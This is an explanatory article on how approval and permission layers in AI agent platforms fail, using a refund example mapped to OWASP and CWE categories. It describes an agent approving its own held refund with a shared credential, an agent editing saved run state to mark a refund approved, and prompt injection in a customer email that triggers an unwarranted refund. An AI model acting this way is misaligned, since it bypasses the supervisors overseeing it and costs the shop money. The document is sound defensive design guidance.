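# Broken access control and insecure design in AI agent platforms with approval and permission layers

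## What do permission rules and approvals do in an agent platform?

An AI agent platform is software that connects a language model to tools, which are functions that do things such as look up an order, send an email, run a shell command or refund a customer. The model produces text, and the platform turns some of that text into actions. Because some of those actions are harmful or hard to undo, many platforms check tool calls before running them. Permission rules set in advance allow or block routine calls, and approvals hold riskier calls until a person or a policy service decides.

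The approval and permission layer protects a tool only on routes that pass through the layer. Developers can overlook the route an action takes when the platform resumes saved work after a pause. If a held action then runs without approval, the fault lies in ordinary software and falls under Broken Access Control and Insecure Design, two categories in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web application security risks.

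### One turn of an agent

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a five-step exchange between platform and model. The platform sends the model a prompt and definitions of the available tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The platform runs the matching code, then sends the result back to the model with the earlier messages. The model then returns either a final answer or more tool calls. One response can contain several calls, each with an identifier that links it to its result. The platform stores the messages, tool calls and results as the session history and uses it to continue the run.

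In this arrangement, the model only requests a refund, and a separate part of the platform, the executor, runs the code that moves the money. The executor is ordinary software that developers can read and test. It receives the same kind of request whether the model was responding to an honest complaint or to an instruction hidden in an email, so a check placed just before the executor covers both cases.

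OpenAI offers a strict setting that makes a tool call's arguments conform to the declared schema. This constrains only their form, so a $5,000 refund to a customer who is owed $50 can still satisfy the schema, and a separate control has to block it.

### Where a rule acts and where an approval acts

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent with one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. The shop lets the agent refund up to $100 on its own, but a larger refund needs a supervisor's approval.

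A customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The model returns a tool call for a $40 refund on that order. Before the executor runs the call, the platform checks it against its permission rules. These are standing policies that allow a call, refuse it or require a decision on it. The amount is within the limit, so the executor issues the refund without an employee reviewing it.

The next customer wants a $250 refund for a chair. The same rule applies to the same tool, but it requires a decision for this amount, so the refund tool is now a gated tool. The platform holds the call and shows it to a supervisor. If she approves, the platform writes a decision record of who decided what, about which call, and when. The executor may then run only that refund, for $250 on that order.

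The shop wrote its permission rule before either customer got in touch, and the rule covers calls that nobody has seen yet. The supervisor's approval comes after the model has produced a call, and it covers only that call. A platform can apply the rule correctly but fail to enforce the approval. It can hold the $250 refund and still pay it out an hour later if the code that continues the run does not check for the supervisor's decision.

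Anthropic documents a fuller set of rules for Claude Code, its coding agent. Allow rules let a tool run without manual approval, ask rules prompt the user, and deny rules block the call. Claude Code checks them in the order deny, ask, allow and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic also states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in a prompt influence which calls the model makes, but they don't change which calls are permitted. If the shop wrote "never refund more than $100 without a supervisor" into its agent's instructions, the agent would probably attempt fewer large refunds, but the instruction would not block any it did attempt.

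Order matters in another way in the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's library for building other agents. A tool call can pass through six steps, in this order: hooks (code the developer attaches to run before a tool), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and a callback in which the application can ask a person for approval. Anthropic warns that a call approved at an earlier step never reaches the callback. Suppose the shop puts the refund tool on its allow list and its $100 test in the callback. The allow rule approves every refund, so the test never runs and the shop pays the $250 refund. The TypeScript version of the library prints a warning when it detects this kind of configuration but doesn't block the call. Anthropic recommends putting such a check in a hook, which also runs for calls that an allow rule would approve.

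An approval can also work much like a rule. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command with the "don't ask again" option, the software saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same repository. OpenAI's agent library lets an application make an approval last for the rest of the run. A supervisor who picked such an option for the $250 chair may well think she approved only that refund, but she would also have approved every later refund in that run, whatever its size.

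### Why waiting means saving

A program can wait for a policy service to answer, since that can take a fraction of a second, but a supervisor may take hours or days. The callback in Anthropic's library can stay pending indefinitely. However, Anthropic advises developers to defer the call if the answer may take longer than the process can reasonably keep running. The process then exits, and the run continues later from the saved session.

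To make that possible, the platform has to store the session history, the pending call with its arguments, and the fact that the call still awaits a decision, so that a different process can continue the run. To resume, that process loads the saved state, often on another machine and sometimes under a newer version of the code. It took no part in the pause, so unless the stored state shows that the $250 refund was waiting for a supervisor and the code reads that entry, the refund looks like any other unfinished work.

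Circumstances can also change while the agent waits for approval. A colleague may have already refunded the chair by phone. LangChain, which makes the agent framework LangGraph, advises developers to recheck prices, inventory and policy after a long pause, before the code makes its change.

### Three frameworks

The OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit all pause gated tools and resume them later. According to their 2026 documentation, they differ in how much checking they do for the developer.

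According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a developer using the OpenAI library marks a tool as needing approval, either always or through a function that inspects the arguments. The shop's function would return true for amounts over $100. The library evaluates this setting when the call is about to run. If the call needs approval and the library finds no stored decision, it records a pending approval instead of running the tool. At the end of the turn, it pauses the run and hands all pending items to the application. The application can convert the run's state to text, store it in a database and load it in another process. It collects the answers, marks each item as approved or rejected, and runs the agent again from the same state. If the supervisor has answered only one of two requests, the answered call can proceed and the other pauses the run again.

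A missing decision therefore means no refund, which is the right default. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* extends this principle to cybersecurity work, where the application should fail closed (refuse the action) if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The decisions are stored in the saved state, and anyone who can alter that state can alter them, so the database needs as much protection as the refund tool.

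LangGraph offers a more general mechanism. It represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code, and the developer calls a function named "interrupt" wherever the run should stop. LangGraph then saves the state and waits indefinitely. To continue, the application invokes the graph again with the same thread ID, which identifies the saved state, and passes in a value. The interrupt function returns that value to the code that called it. LangGraph doesn't check the value unless the developer has declared a typed schema for it, and the developer's code determines whether it counts as an approval. For companies that keep approvals in a separate system, LangChain says that the value shows only that the operator has returned, and that the application should look up the decision in that system.

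LangGraph also restarts the interrupted node from its beginning, so any code before the interrupt runs a second time. A node that paid a refund and then paused to ask about a follow-up email would pay the refund again on resuming. LangChain tells developers to place such effects after the interrupt or make them idempotent, so that repeating them changes nothing further.

LangChain also supplies a ready-made review layer on top of LangGraph, described in *Human-in-the-loop*. A developer lists the tools that need review and the answers a reviewer may give: approve the call, edit it, reject it, or respond in place of the tool. A condition on the arguments can limit review to some calls, which is how the shop would set its $100 limit. The component evaluates the condition again when the run resumes. If the condition no longer requires review, the tool runs and the reviewer's answer has no effect,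 even if she rejected the call.

Suppose the shop's condition reads the current limit from a settings table, and a manager raises the limit to $300 while the chair refund is waiting. If the supervisor then rejects the refund, it still goes out. LangChain documents this behavior and tells developers that the condition must return the same result for the same call. The instruction is sound, but the gate's safety then depends on every developer having read it.

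Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* gives the example of a reimbursement tool that needs confirmation for amounts over 1,000. In Python and Go, the developer attaches a threshold function to the tool, and the framework pauses calls that exceed the threshold. In TypeScript, the developer writes the check inside the tool's own code, and if they forget it, the tool runs without confirmation. Google's TypeScript sample reports a large reimbursement as approved by a manager once it receives a positive confirmation, but it doesn't check who sent the confirmation. An application that copies the sample has to add that check. Google labels the confirmation feature experimental, and it does not work with two of ADK's session services, one for databases and one for Google's Vertex AI cloud. A team that expects to wait days for an approval would need to look at that limitation first.

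### The OWASP Top 10:2025

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit community that publishes free guidance on software security. Its Top 10 ranks categories of risk, and the 2025 list is the eighth edition. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) explains how OWASP compiled the list. Security companies and other contributors supplied test data for more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP grouped the data by CWE, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, which is a numbered catalogue of kinds of software weakness maintained by the research organization MITRE. For each CWE, OWASP asked how many applications the contributors had tested and how many had at least one instance, so an application with four instances counts the same as one with 4,000. OWASP combined these rates with scores for exploitability and impact drawn from CVEs, the public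 records of individual vulnerabilities.

The data determined eight of the ten categories. Practitioners chose the other two in a survey because test data lag behind practice. It can take years before testers can check for a new weakness reliably and at scale.

A01:2025, Broken Access Control, covers failures to enforce who may do what. CPO Magazine's examples include bypassed checks and the lack of a "deny by default" design. A06:2025, Insecure Design, covers missing or inadequate protections in a system's design, which even faultless code would not fix.

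A01 kept first place, and on average 3.73% of the tested applications had one or more of its 40 CWEs. Cryptographic Failures had a higher average, 3.80%, but came fourth, so the percentage alone does not explain the rank. In *Awareness for Web Security*, the security consultant Wenz attributes A01's top position to its large number of CWEs, and 40 is the most that OWASP allowed in any category. Insecure Design fell from fourth place to sixth, partly because Security Misconfiguration and Software Supply Chain Failures overtook it. OWASP also reports noticeable improvement across the industry in secure design and in threat modeling, which means working out how a system could be attacked.

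These OWASP figures describe applications in general, so they don't show what share of agent platforms lack an approval check. That share could be much higher or much lower than 3.73%.

OWASP's category numbers change between editions. Insecure Design is A06 in the 2025 edition but was A04 in 2021, when A06 meant Vulnerable and Outdated Components, a category OWASP has since widened into Software Supply Chain Failures. A report that cites "A06" without a year may therefore concern an unpatched library. The categories are also too broad to identify a specific flaw. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* prohibits using the category's own number to classify a real vulnerability, so a finding also needs a specific CWE.

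The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 10 and still updates an older Top 10 for applications built on language models. Two risks on the agentic list, "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" and "Identity and Privilege Abuse", resemble the refund case. But OWASP's general list is more useful for finding a missing approval check, because the executor and the code that resumes a run are ordinary application software.

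## What counts as broken access control when an agent calls a tool?

Access control determines whether a subject may perform an action on an object. The subject is the person or program that acts, and the object is whatever the action affects, such as an order or a refund. MITRE's *CWE-863* defines authorization as determining whether a user with a known identity may access a given resource. Authentication, which establishes that identity, comes first. Authorization can still fail after a platform authenticates a customer correctly, for example if it pays her a refund she isn't entitled to.

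In an ordinary web shop, the subject is usually the customer who clicked the button. When an agent issues refunds, there are at least three subjects: the customer who requests the refund, the agent that issues it, and the supervisor who decides on larger amounts.

### What each subject may do

The shop from the earlier example could divide the rights as follows.

| Action | Customer | Agent | Supervisor |
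|---|---|---|---|
| Request a refund | On her own orders | On the orders of the customer it is serving | No |
| Issue a refund of up to $100 | No | On those same orders | No |
| Issue a larger refund | No | Only after an approval of that refund | No |
| Approve or reject a larger refund | No | No | Yes, but only for her own shop and never on her own purchases |
| Change the $100 limit | No | No | No |

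Only a fourth subject, the manager, can change the limit. For the $250 chair refund, the customer must own the order, the agent must have the right to use the refund tool, and the supervisor must have approved this refund. If the platform checks only the agent's right to use the tool, it pays the refund without confirming that the customer owns the order or that the supervisor approved it.

When a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop, the same person usually requests the change, owns the files and approves the commands. MITRE's *CWE-862* warns that authorization weaknesses may arise when a single-user application moves to a multi-user environment. The same can happen when a company moves a personal agent to a shared server. Code that only checks whether "the user" approved was adequate on the laptop, but on the server it must also check which user approved and whether that user was allowed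 to.

### Missing and faulty checks

Seven of the weaknesses in MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* apply directly to tool calls. Many of the others concern file paths, cookies or leaked information.

Missing authorization (CWE-862) means a product doesn't check authorization when someone attempts an action. The shop has this weakness if its code resumes a run and passes the $250 refund to the executor without checking for an approval decision. The fix is to check for the decision just before the refund runs and refuse the refund if there is none. MITRE lists the weakness as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning technology but gives no figure. One of its real-world examples is a workflow product that let users trigger workflows they had no access to.

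A check can also be at the wrong level. MITRE gives the example of a database that restricts medical records to one database user, although only the patient and the patient's doctor should see each record. Likewise, the shop's database may accept refund entries only from the executor's account. That restriction keeps other programs out, but it can't verify that the customer is owed the refund. That check has to be in code that can look up orders, limits and approvals.

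Incorrect authorization, CWE-863, means the product performs an authorization check but does it incorrectly. In MITRE's example, a medical website reads the user's role from a cookie, which the user can change. An agent platform has the same flaw if it decides whether a refund was approved by reading a field in the tool call's arguments, because the model writes those arguments. The platform should read the decision from a store that neither the customer nor the agent can write to.

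MITRE also describes a product that treated negative access rights as positive ones. The shop could make a similar error by checking only whether a decision record exists. If the supervisor rejects the chair refund, her rejection creates a record, and the refund still goes out. The code should require a recorded approval and refuse in every other case.

A check may also fail when several actions arrive together. GitProxy, a program that sits between developers and a code repository, had a flaw that let users bypass explicit approvals when pushing multiple branches. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public list of vulnerability records, includes the flaw under CWE-863. One model response can contain several tool calls, and each needs its own check, so agent developers should test the equivalent case.

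The shop's order-lookup tool has a different problem if a customer can type a stranger's order number and receive the stranger's name and address. MITRE's *CWE-639* covers this weakness, in which a user can reach another user's record by changing the key that identifies it. In its example, a website shows each customer a menu of her own invoices, but the server returns the invoice for whatever number the browser sends.

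This tool may have no approval step, because looking up an order seems harmless. A permission rule based on the tool's name wouldn't help, since both customers are allowed to look up orders. MITRE uses the term "horizontal authorization" for keeping users with equal privileges out of each other's data. To fix the flaw, the tool should take the customer's identity from her authenticated session rather than from the model, and return an order only if it belongs to her.

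### Routes that avoid the check

MITRE's *CWE-424* describes products that do not sufficiently protect every path to a restricted function. Suppose the shop checks refunds from one entry point, the chat, but not from another, a nightly job that retries failed payments. If the job calls the executor directly, it can pay a refund that the chat route would have held. MITRE places this weakness under a broader one, "Not Using Complete Mediation", where mediation means checking each access. The shop can fix this by checking refunds at the executor, which both entry points use.

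MITRE's *CWE-425*, direct request, covers the web version of this mistake. Developers assume that users can reach a page only by following the intended steps, so they check authorization at some steps and not others. The entry also describes applications that perform the second step in a sequence without verifying that the first one succeeded.

An approval is a step of this kind. If any caller can resume a run through its web address, a caller can skip the supervisor. The code behind that address must therefore check for the approval on its own, regardless of which page the caller came from.

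CWE-425 is a more specific form of both CWE-862 and CWE-424, and MITRE advises looking for the more specific entry when classifying a flaw. An unprotected resume address therefore belongs under CWE-425. That entry covers web applications, so if a background worker resumes the run without a check, CWE-862 or CWE-424 fits better.

The list of tools can itself give an agent access it shouldn't have. MITRE's *CWE-749* covers interfaces that include a dangerous function without properly restricting it. The developer may have meant to expose the function to only a few outsiders, or to none. Suppose the shop's developer turns an entire payment library into tools for the agent. The model can then call not only the refund function but also one that changes the bank account where the shop receives its money.

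MITRE warns that exposing a function gives an attacker that function's privileges. It advises developers to list which functions all users may call, which only a few privileged users may call, and which nobody should call directly. At the shop, changing the bank account belongs in the last group. The developer should leave it out of the tool definitions, and the executor should reject any call to it.

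MITRE rates the likelihood of exploitation as high for missing authorization, incorrect authorization and user-controlled keys, but low for exposed functions. The low rating deserves little weight for AI agents because MITRE last changed it in 2017, before developers began giving language models sets of functions to call, and because MITRE describes the weakness as under-reported and under-studied.

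### Access control on the approval endpoint

The supervisor sends decisions to the platform through an approval endpoint, a web address that records them. Anyone who can submit a valid approval there can release a held refund. The executor may check every record correctly and still pay, because the record of an unauthorized approval looks genuine. The endpoint therefore needs access control as strict as the refund tool's.

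The endpoint must check that the logged-in person may decide on this kind of call and this amount. In one of MITRE's real cases, a platform for building language-model applications let users who were not administrators enable or disable apps through certain endpoints. Google's TypeScript sample reports a manager's approval without checking who sent the confirmation, so the sender may not be authorized. The endpoint should take the approver's identity from her authenticated session, since a name in the request doesn't prove who sent it. It should also compare her with the customer, so that a supervisor who bought the chair can't approve her own refund.

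Many platforms serve several companies, or tenants, from the same software. A supervisor at one shop may approve refunds, but only for that shop. If the endpoint checks only that she is a supervisor before loading the pending refund identified in her request, she can decide on another company's refund. This is another case of the user-controlled key weakness. GCVE records a similar flaw from 2024 in Grafana, a dashboard product, where administrators of one organization could delete pending invitations in another.

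The fix is to load the pending refund and check that it belongs to the supervisor's company. MITRE also suggests making identifiers hard to guess. That makes random attempts less likely to succeed, but identifiers appear in links and logs, so the platform still needs the check.

The agent's own credentials create a problem that ordinary web shops rarely have. Suppose the agent can also send web requests or run shell commands, and the approval endpoint accepts the service credential that the agent uses to read orders. The agent could then approve its own refund without anyone intending it. A model working through a customer's complaint might find that the refund is waiting for a decision and approve it as one more step in handling the complaint.

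Under the table of rights, the agent may never approve a refund, so the endpoint has to refuse the agent's identity even when the credential is valid. The agent's tools should also have no access to the credentials of supervisors or any policy service. Otherwise the agent could use one to approve a refund, and the decision record could name a supervisor who never saw it.

Even a request from the supervisor's own browser may not reflect her decision, because a malicious page can make her browser send a request to a site where she is already logged in. MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)* lists this weakness, cross-site request forgery, under A01 and defines it as failing to verify that the user intended the request. Web frameworks commonly guard against it with a secret value that the genuine page includes and other sites can't read. The approval page needs this protection because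 one forged request could release a payment.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse its authority even when nobody has broken into it and its code contains no obvious mistake. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes such a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. That directory also contained the billing records.

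The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy argued that the code was correct when its developers wrote it and became wrong when the company added the permission. The compiler now had authority from both the company and the user. It should have used the company's for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which applied to which file.

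An agent is in the same position when its credentials are broader than its user's rights. Suppose the shop's agent signs in to a payment company with a credential that can refund any order. A customer gives an order number that belongs to someone else and asks for $40. The amount is under the limit, so no supervisor sees the request. The payment company checks that the shop may issue refunds, then pays, but no one checks whether this customer may request a refund on that order.

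MITRE's *CWE-441* defines the weakness as a product failing to preserve the original source of a request before forwarding it to an outside party, so that the product appears to be the source. In one of its examples, a low-privilege program on a chip uses a more privileged component to copy protected data. The fix is to forward the program's identity with the request, so that the access check blocks the copy. The shop can likewise pass the customer's identity to the refund tool and check her right to the order as well as the agent's right to the tool. If the payment company has no record of the shop's customers, the shop must complete the check before it sends the request.

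Tymshare first let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Hardy reports that some applications soon needed more than two. An agent that waits for approvals already has three: the customer's rights, its own credentials and the supervisor's decision. The supervisor's authority should cover only the $250 chair refund.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorize its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. The shop could likewise give its agent references to the current customer's orders instead of a single credential that covers every order. Another customer's order number would then be useless, because the agent would have no reference to that order.

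Semgrep, a security company, recommends capabilities for AI agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different, so a developer can't assume that a more detailed access list can replace capabilities. But Hardy reported that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. An agent platform built on existing databases and payment services would probably have to mix the two, so checking the customer's identity is the easier repair for most teams.

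The term "confused deputy" can describe almost any attack. MITRE notes that even in SQL injection, where an attacker's input changes a database command, the vulnerable program already has authority over the data. The term is most useful when the platform has failed to preserve the identity of whoever made the request. A July 2026 record in GCVE applies it to an AI model router that could let unauthenticated callers use its stored credentials, but the record also lists three authentication weaknesses. The router would need to verify a caller's identity before it could preserve it.

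### How prompt injection differs

Prompt injection occurs when text that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions that the model then follows. This changes which tool calls the model generates, while access control determines whether the platform carries them out.

Injection and missing authorization were separate flaws long before language models. MITRE's example of missing authorization is a function that looks up employees in a database. It guards against SQL injection but never checks whether the person asking may see the employee's record. Likewise, a shop could filter out every hidden instruction and still pay the $250 refund without approval, because an honest request for a refund on a broken chair runs the same code, which doesn't check for approval.

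Sound access control doesn't ensure that the model's requests are sensible. Suppose hidden text in a customer's email persuades the agent to refund $90 for an undamaged lamp. The customer owns the order and the amount is below the limit, so every check passes. The shop loses $90 to prompt injection even though its access control worked as designed. It could lower the limit or require evidence of damage, but those are policy changes. Injected text can also distort the explanation a supervisor reads, and she may then approve a refund she would otherwise have rejected.

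An investigator can tell broken access control from other faults by imagining that a trusted employee had submitted the same tool call for the same customer. If the platform should have rejected that call but allowed it, its access control is broken, whatever led the model to make the call. If the platform was right to allow it, the fault is in the model's choice or the shop's policy. One incident can involve both kinds of fault, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. Developers can test the access control without a model by sending the executor a fixed call and checking whether the executor rejects it.

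### Would a well-behaved model make the checks unnecessary?

A shared platform needs to check tool calls even if the model never requests an improper refund and always waits for the supervisor, because several of the flaws don't involve the model. A held refund can still go out if the nightly job retries it, a caller opens the resume address, or a supervisor at another company approves the payment. Good model behavior does more to reduce the need for checks on a personal agent that holds only its user's rights, since there the checks mainly protect the user from the model's mistakes.

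Even when the model does make the call, a model that isn't malicious can still lack the facts it needs to decide whether the action is authorized. Tymshare's compiler wasn't malicious, and it still destroyed the billing records. A model may see a polite customer and a valid order number, but only the shop's database shows whether the order belongs to that customer. The session history may contain an apparent approval from the supervisor, but anyone who can add text to that history could have written it. The model could call a tool to verify either fact, but the shop would then be relying on that tool for the authorization check.

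A well-behaved model is still useful because it sends supervisors fewer pointless requests, so they can give more attention to the rest. It also helps in cases that access control permits. For example, a model that ignored the hidden instruction would have saved the shop the $90 it refunded for an undamaged lamp.

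## When is a missing approval check a design flaw?

A held refund can go out without approval because a developer coded the check badly or because the platform's design never called for one. OWASP's *A04:2021* (2021), which describes Insecure Design in the previous edition of the Top 10, separates these faults because they have different causes and remedies. Developers can fix implementation defects in a secure design by correcting the code, but if the design lacks a control it needs, even a perfect implementation leaves the gap open.

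One of OWASP's examples is a cinema chain that asks for a deposit only when a group booking exceeds fifteen people. An attacker might reserve six hundred seats across all the chain's cinemas in a few requests. The booking code may apply the limit correctly to each group, but no rule limits the total.

The shop's $100 limit has the same gap. It applies to each refund separately, so the agent could pay three refunds of $90 on a $270 table without involving a supervisor. The shop needs a rule about the total refunded on an order, even though no developer made a mistake. OWASP attributes gaps like this partly to a lack of business risk profiling, which leaves a team without a clear idea of how much security the system needs.

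### Three versions of the refund platform

A reviewer can start with a simple test: does the written design say what must happen in this case?

Suppose the design requires a supervisor's approval for refunds over $100 and pauses the run while she decides, but doesn't specify what the process that resumes the run must check. If the developer builds exactly this and the resumed run pays the $250 chair refund without her decision, the missing check is a design flaw.

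The rule about refunds over $100 states the result the shop wants but doesn't make any part of the software responsible for the check. The developers who wrote the pause and resume code could therefore each expect the other's code to do it. So even if the rule covers resumed refunds, the missing check isn't only a developer's failure to follow it. The design should require the executor to find an approval for each refund over $100 before paying it, including after a resume.

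Suppose the design contains that sentence, but the developer's code looks up approvals by customer instead of by refund. Last week the supervisor approved a $120 refund for the same customer's rug. The code finds that approval and issues the refund for the chair. This is an implementation defect, which MITRE would class as incorrect authorization. The developer can correct the lookup and add a test with two refunds for one customer, without changing the design.

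In another version, the design keeps the approval page's "Continue" button inactive until the supervisor approves, but the server resumes the run whenever it receives a request to continue. Even though the developer implements this design correctly, a user can resume the run without approval by altering the page in the browser or sending the request without using the page.

This design does specify what must happen, so the reviewer has to ask whether coding it exactly as written would have stopped the refund. It would not have, so the flaw is in the design. MONARC's *A04:2021* (2021), which reproduces an early wording of OWASP's category, distinguishes a missing control from an ineffective one. Its example of an ineffective control is a tax-relief program that pays too much because it doesn't verify that all inputs carry valid signatures. The browser rule is ineffective in the same way. OWASP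 recommends enforcing access control in trusted server-side code, where an attacker can't change the check.

If the team wrote no design, the test can't be applied, and it is safer to assume a design flaw because other routes to the refund tool may lack the check too. MITRE notes that automated tools may find interfaces that require no authorization, but a person must determine whether that violates the business logic. For example, the shop may have meant to let its agent look up orders without approval, but it didn't mean to let the agent pay $250 without it.

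A shop that builds on a framework depends on the framework's design as well as its own. LangChain documents that its review component can run a call despite a rejection if the condition for review no longer holds when execution resumes. The component is then working as designed, but if the shop requires every rejection to stop a refund and relies on the component alone to enforce this, the shop's own design is flawed. The IEEE Center for Secure Design compiled a list of common design flaws from its members' data. The center observes there that designs often depend on existing parts working correctly, and it advises designers to "earn or give, but never assume, trust".

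### Six A06 weaknesses in an agent platform

MITRE lists 39 weaknesses under A06:2025. Six of them apply closely to approvals.

GCVE's *Improper Enforcement of Behavioral Workflow* (CWE-841) defines this weakness as a failure to ensure that someone performs required actions in the right order. The shop's order is request, decision, payment, so a resumed run that goes straight from request to payment has this weakness. The shop can fix it by storing each refund's stage on the server and making a waiting refund payable only once its approval is recorded.

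GCVE lists 129 vulnerabilities under CWE-841, including a 2025 flaw in FreeScout, a help-desk program. Users could reach a function without completing all the steps before it and change a mailbox's attributes. The count is a poor guide to how often products skip a required step. Another FreeScout flaw on the list let users with editing rights change other people's passwords, because the program accepted a password field it should have checked for.

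**Client-side enforcement of server-side security (CWE-602).** The inactive "Continue" button is an example in a browser, but the same weakness can occur in a desktop app that applies the permission rules and then sends the tool call to a company's server. If the server runs every call it receives, an altered or outdated copy of the app can skip the rules, so the server must apply them itself. The weakness doesn't arise when a coding agent runs commands only on its user's laptop, because there is no server to protect.

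**External control of critical state data (CWE-642).** A saved run contains the pending refund and its status. If the shop keeps saved runs in a folder that the agent's file-writing tool can reach, the agent could mark its own refund as approved, either by mistake or because of an injected instruction. The platform should store this state where the agent's tools can't write. If the state has to leave the platform, for instance to pass through a browser, the platform should check it for changes when it returns.

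**Reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision (CWE-807).** Suppose the shop exempts refunds for duplicate charges from approval because they seem routine. The model fills in the reason for each refund from the customer's message. A customer who writes that the shop charged her twice for the chair can therefore get $250 without a supervisor seeing the request. The executor should check the payment records for the second charge instead of relying on the reason the model filled in.

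The same weakness occurs when a platform skips approval for any tool whose own description marks it as read-only. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that a malicious tool server can falsify such descriptions or change a tool's definition after its initial approval. The platform should keep its own list of tools that require approval and require a new decision when a tool's definition changes.

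**Trust boundary violation (CWE-501)** means mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure. A session history can hold customers' emails, web pages and tool results, and OWASP notes that fetched pages and tool responses become instructions when an agent reads them. If the shop also records the supervisor's decision there as an ordinary message, a customer's text could be mistaken for her approval. Her decision belongs in a separate store that only the approval endpoint can write to.

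A **race condition (CWE-362)** can occur if two processes resume the same run at the same moment. Each reads the supervisor's approval, finds no record of a payment and pays $250, so the customer receives $500. To prevent this, the platform needs to claim the approval in a single database operation that only one process can complete.

A race condition (CWE-362) can look like a pure coding error, and OWASP's 2021 list for Insecure Design didn't include it. The test used for the refund platform also helps here. The double refund is an implementation defect if the design limits each approval to one payment. If the design doesn't specify how many times an approval may be used, the design is flawed as well.

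Four of the six are broad entries that MITRE calls Classes, and the other two, CWE-501 and CWE-807, are at the more specific Base level. MITRE's *2025 key insights* (2025) recommends using a Base or narrower entry whenever an accurate one exists. CWE-425 therefore remains the better label for an unprotected resume address, and a reviewer can mention CWE-841 to explain what the design lacked.

### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

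The A06 list also includes a general entry, "Violation of Secure Design Principles". The best-known set of such principles is the eight that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Two of them explain most of the failures in the refund platform.

Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to recovery, maintenance and shutdown as well as to normal operation. Resuming a saved run resembles recovery because a process picks up unfinished work that it didn't start. A design breaks the principle if it checks a refund before the run pauses but not after it resumes, or if it checks refunds in the chat but lets a maintenance job pay them directly.

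They also warned against remembering the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority behind it may change. An approval that lasts for the rest of a run is one such remembered result. Suppose the supervisor approves all refunds in a run on Monday and leaves the company on Tuesday. If the run resumes on Wednesday and relies on the stored approval, it pays refunds that the supervisor no longer has the authority to approve. A design that permits lasting approvals needs to define when they end and which events cancel them.

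Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule explicitly permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favor this approach because a developer's mistake then tends to block a legitimate request, and someone soon complains. In a system that allows everything except what it explicitly forbids, a mistake tends to let through a request that should have been blocked, and nobody may notice in normal use.

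A shop breaks this principle if it lists the tools that need approval and lets all others run. If a developer adds a tool that issues store credit and forgets to list it, the agent can issue credit without approval. If the shop instead lists the tools that may run without approval, the platform holds the forgotten tool until someone classifies it. A timeout can also let actions through without approval. If a shop's written rule is to release a refund when no supervisor answers within a day, the refund goes out unapproved even if the developers code the rule perfectly.

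Checking every access takes time, and refusing by default sends more requests to supervisors, who may start approving them without reading. The shop can reduce the number of requests by explicitly permitting harmless tools, without letting unlisted tools run.

### Where the categories overlap

If an agent run resumes and issues a refund without approval, the effect fits A01 (broken access control) because the platform made a payment it should have refused. If the design never required a check on resume, the cause also fits A06 (insecure design). OWASP says it's "basically impossible" to create ten categories without some overlap. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) reproduces the current description of A01, which includes performing a business function outside the user's limits and bypassing checks by modifying internal application state.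 Either could describe a run that resumes without approval.

OWASP prefers to name root causes rather than symptoms, which favors A06 when the design omitted the check. But the scope of A06 is unclear. According to IBM, OWASP's Andrew van der Stock described the category, when it was new, as covering any control that is missing, ineffective or bypassable. Taken literally, that would include almost every access control failure, even the badly coded lookup. OWASP's written distinction between design and implementation is narrower and more useful, because the team can use it to identify what to repair.

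A reviewer's choice of CWE often determines the category. MITRE places missing authorization under A01 and improper workflow enforcement under A06, so two careful reviewers could put the same missing check in different categories. A report on the chair refund should state both the effect and the cause, and a team that counts findings by category should count it once.

Three other categories border on this case.

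A08, Software or Data Integrity Failures, applies when the platform accepts altered data or code without verifying it. If someone changes the saved chair refund from $250 to $2,500 after the approval, the executor may find a genuine approval and still pay the wrong amount. A08 is hard to separate from A06 because OWASP describes A08 partly as a failure to maintain trust boundaries but maps trust boundary violation (CWE-501) to A06.

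A09, Security Logging and Alerting Failures, covers failures that keep people from noticing an incident. A missing log entry can hide a refund for months, but it doesn't release the refund. A decision record acts as a control if the executor requires it before paying, because a missing record then stops the refund. If only auditors read the record, it is just a log, and the money has already gone by the time they read it. OWASP also considers logs without alerts to be of little use for identifying incidents.

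A10, Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions, is new in 2025 and includes failing open. It applies if the executor requests a decision from the approval service, receives no answer and makes the payment anyway. If the design doesn't specify what to do when the service is down, it also has an A06 flaw. A10 doesn't apply if the resume code never requests a decision, because no exceptional condition has occurred. Shutting down the approval service in a test would expose the fail-open fault but not the missing request.

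### The proposed CWE for bypassed approvals

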